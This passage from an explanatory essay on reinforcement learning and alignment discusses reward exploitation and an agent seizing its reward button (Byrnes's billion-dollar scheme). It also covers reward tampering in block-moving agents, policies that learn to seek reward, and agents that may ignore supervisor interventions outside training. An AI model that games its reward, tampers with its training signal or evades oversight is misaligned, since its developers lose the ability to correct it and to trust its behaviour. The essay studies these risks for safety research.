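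Byrnes does not make the same claim about the language models of 2025. They learned most of their behaviour by imitating human text, so he takes their friendly manner as some evidence of friendly behaviour in general. An agent that learns almost everything from reward does not pick up human habits this way. He also wrote that bad behaviour was increasing as developers used more reinforcement learning to improve language models' performance. His argument therefore applies more strongly to language models that learn more of their behaviour from reward.

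One commenter on Byrnes's essay thought that reward exploitation might limit itself. In the commenter's view, agents that exploit their rewards will produce research papers that only look good and code that only passes its tests, so developers will have to solve the problem before AI can become very capable. The commenter argued that AlphaZero avoided the problem because the rules of a board game leave little to exploit.

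Byrnes answered with a simple scheme in which a person tells an AI system to earn a billion dollars and presses a reward button only after checking that the money is there. The person does not have to understand the work, just as people can tell whether an umbrella keeps them dry without knowing how to make one. Developers would get a useful and profitable agent without giving it good goals, and the scheme would work until the agent could seize the button.

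The commenter hoped that such agents could then do the research needed to align their successors. Byrnes doubts this because people would press the button for whatever convinces them, and researchers have long disagreed about which alignment arguments are correct. The commenter believes that checking a solution is generally much easier than finding it. They therefore disagree largely about how reliably people can judge research. Human ratings of any plan are also limited by how reliably people can judge it.

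One commenter made a different criticism, that Byrnes concentrates too much on exploits. An agent learns much of its behaviour while it is too weak to force anyone to do anything, and it would be punished for trying. The commenter thought its values would therefore more likely settle on some complicated stand-in for reward that leads to strange behaviour in new situations. Byrnes replied that a chess program can first learn that losing its queen is bad and still discover a good queen sacrifice. Similarly, people found ice cream and video games, which reward the brain strongly although nothing like them existed when human drives evolved.

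Developers need a better reward function if the agent keeps exploring until it finds what the function rewards, but more varied training if its values settle early. Byrnes's examples show that exploration can overcome early habits, though his example of the avoided drug shows that it sometimes does not.

Shorter-term goals, as in MONA, would avoid many of these problems. Byrnes thinks this approach is too limiting, because he agrees with Silver and Sutton that long-term planning is probably necessary for AGI. Silver and Sutton value strategies that people would not think of, while Farquhar and colleagues designed MONA to keep agents from learning strategies that people cannot evaluate.

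### Reward as a multiplier and reward as a target

All of this leaves open what it means for an agent to pursue reward. Alex Turner has argued that reward shapes a policy without being the policy's target. The usual policy-gradient update shows what he means:

$$\Delta\theta = \eta\,(R - b)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)$$

Here θ is the network's weights, η the step size, R the total reward and b the reward expected beforehand. The reward only multiplies the update. It is not an input to the policy, and the network never has to represent it.

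Suppose a robot without a world model learned by this method in the mazes with green signs. "Walk to the green sign" and "walk to the exit" describe the same actions in every training maze, so the robot would get the same rewards and updates under either description. Training makes those actions more likely but doesn't determine which description will fit the robot's behavior in a new maze. If the developers switched off the reward program after training, the robot would still walk the same way.

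An agent like Rahtz and colleagues' planner searches for plans with high predicted reward. If developers reversed the sign of its reward model, its next plan would lead towards what it had avoided. Turner's argument does not apply to the search itself, although the agent's networks are also products of training.

Such a planner's goal depends on whether it scores predicted states or, like MuZero, predicts the reward signal itself. After training, an agent like DreamerV3 acts without searching, so it resembles the policy-gradient robot.

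Turner's argument shows that a policy need not aim at reward, but a policy could still learn to. Suppose two graders score a language model's answers. One rewards short answers, the other rewards long ones, and each question reveals who will grade the answer. A policy that always gives short answers earns 1 point half the time, while one that identifies the grader and answers accordingly earns 1 point every time, so the update favours it. With many graders, the most successful policy may be one that predicts what will earn reward and does it.

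Uesato and colleagues' experiments with block-moving agents show that reward can train a policy to tamper, but they leave open whether the policy had learned to seek reward or only to move blocks.

### Planning inside a model-free agent

An agent without an explicit world model can still plan, although the contrast between the two robots assumed otherwise. "Model-free" describes only the training algorithm, and a neural network can learn internal computations that help it earn reward. A network with memory can process the same situation several times before it acts. If comparing possible routes helps it solve more mazes, the policy-gradient update will strengthen the weights that make the comparison, even though nobody designed the network to plan.

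Bush and colleagues (2025) report finding planning in a model-free agent for Sokoban, the box-pushing puzzle. They used probes and interventions to study what happens inside the network. A probe is a small classifier trained to read some fact from the network's internal activity, such as where a box will go several moves later. If a simple probe can read this early on, the network probably represents future moves rather than just choosing one move at a time.

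A probe alone is weak evidence, because a network can contain information it never uses. Researchers can also intervene by changing the internal activity and watching what the agent does. If they make the activity represent a different route for a box and the agent then pushes the box along that route, the representation helps to cause the behaviour.

Sokoban suits this kind of study, but it may also favour planning. A box pushed into a corner is stuck, so an agent that does not look ahead will often make the puzzle unsolvable. The whole board is visible, and each move has a simple, predictable result. The finding shows that model-free training can produce a planner, but not how often this happens in other settings. A map of the agent's planned moves is also not enough to predict what the agent would pursue if the goal squares looked different.

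### What an agent's choices reveal about its world

Richens and colleagues (2025) prove the related result that sufficiently general goal-directed agents must encode a world model. A simplified version of the reasoning uses the maze robot, whose wheels slip one time in ten when it tries to go north.

An examiner who does not know this number gives the robot a compound task. The robot must turn left or right, then try the step north from the same cell ten times, going back after each success. Turning left completes the task if at most k of the ten steps succeed, and turning right completes it if more than k do. To be good at such tasks, the robot must choose the turn that matches the more likely result.

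| k | Chance of success after turning left | Chance of success after turning right | Best turn |
|---:|---:|---:|---|
| 7 | 7% | 93% | Right |
| 8 | 26% | 74% | Right |
| 9 | 65% | 35% | Left |

The robot switches from right to left at k = 9, so the examiner can conclude that the step succeeds about nine times in ten. With 100 attempts in each task, the same method gives the probability to within about 0.01. The examiner could repeat it for every cell and direction to reconstruct the transition rule from the robot's choices, without looking inside the network or knowing how the robot was trained.

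Suppose the robot only has to reach half of the best possible success rate. It could then also turn right at k = 9, because 35% is more than half of 65%, and the examiner would learn only that the probability lies between 0.9 and 1. Longer tasks recover some of the lost precision. If each task allows only one attempt, however, the examiner learns only whether the step succeeds more often than not. An agent that pursues only immediate goals can therefore do well with very little knowledge of its environment.

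The argument applies only to a robot that can see which cell it is in, can return there, and faces the same probabilities each time. The robot must also be able to handle a very wide range of long and artificial tasks. The robot that learned only to walk to the exit cannot do this, and neither can most of the agents in the experiments described so far. A chatbot cannot fully observe its users or return to an earlier state, so this version of the argument does not directly apply to it.

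Containing a world model is also different from planning with one. An enormous table listing the correct turn for every task would pass the examiner's test without predicting anything or comparing plans. The examiner would be the one to build a model from the information in the table's choices. The Sokoban result covers only one kind of puzzle, but its interventions provide direct evidence about whether the agent uses what it represents.

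### Relying on model-free training for safety

Several arguments for the safety of model-free agents assume that these agents cannot look ahead. In the tampering section, a planner could find a trick it had never tried, while a Q-learning agent had to try it by chance first. That difference holds if the Q-learning agent stores a separate value for each state and action. But a large network that has learned to plan internally could also work out a new trick from familiar facts, if training has given it a goal the trick would serve.

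Such an agent could also lack the main remedy available in a planner with a separate world model, where developers can read the predicted states, show them to people and score them with the current reward function. If the prediction takes place inside a policy network, developers must find and decode it before they can score it. Replacing the reward model would also not change the network's next decision. An agent with an explicit planner may therefore be easier to correct than a model-free one that plans just as well.

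Protections that do not assume the agent is unable to plan are more reliable. A penalty for departing from a reference policy limits how far the agent's behaviour can move from that policy, whatever computation produces the behaviour. Decoupled approval removes the reward for tampering from the training signal if the assumptions of its proof hold, and the proof does not assume that the policy cannot plan. Neither method determines what the agent will do in situations unlike those in training.

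The same applies to Langlois and Everitt's finding that Q-learning ignores interventions by a supervisor. The finding concerns the behaviour that the update rule favours, and a network can generalise differently in settings where it has never encountered the supervisor. Developers who rely on such a property would have to test it in those settings.

The most informative test for the maze robot takes little effort. The developers can hang the green sign away from the exit in some of the training mazes, so that walking to the sign no longer earns the reward, and hold back other mazes to see where the robot goes. This works whether or not the robot has a world model, but only for differences that the developers think of. If nobody notices that every exit in training was also on the north wall, the robot may pass the test with the sign and still walk to the north wall when the exit is elsewhere.
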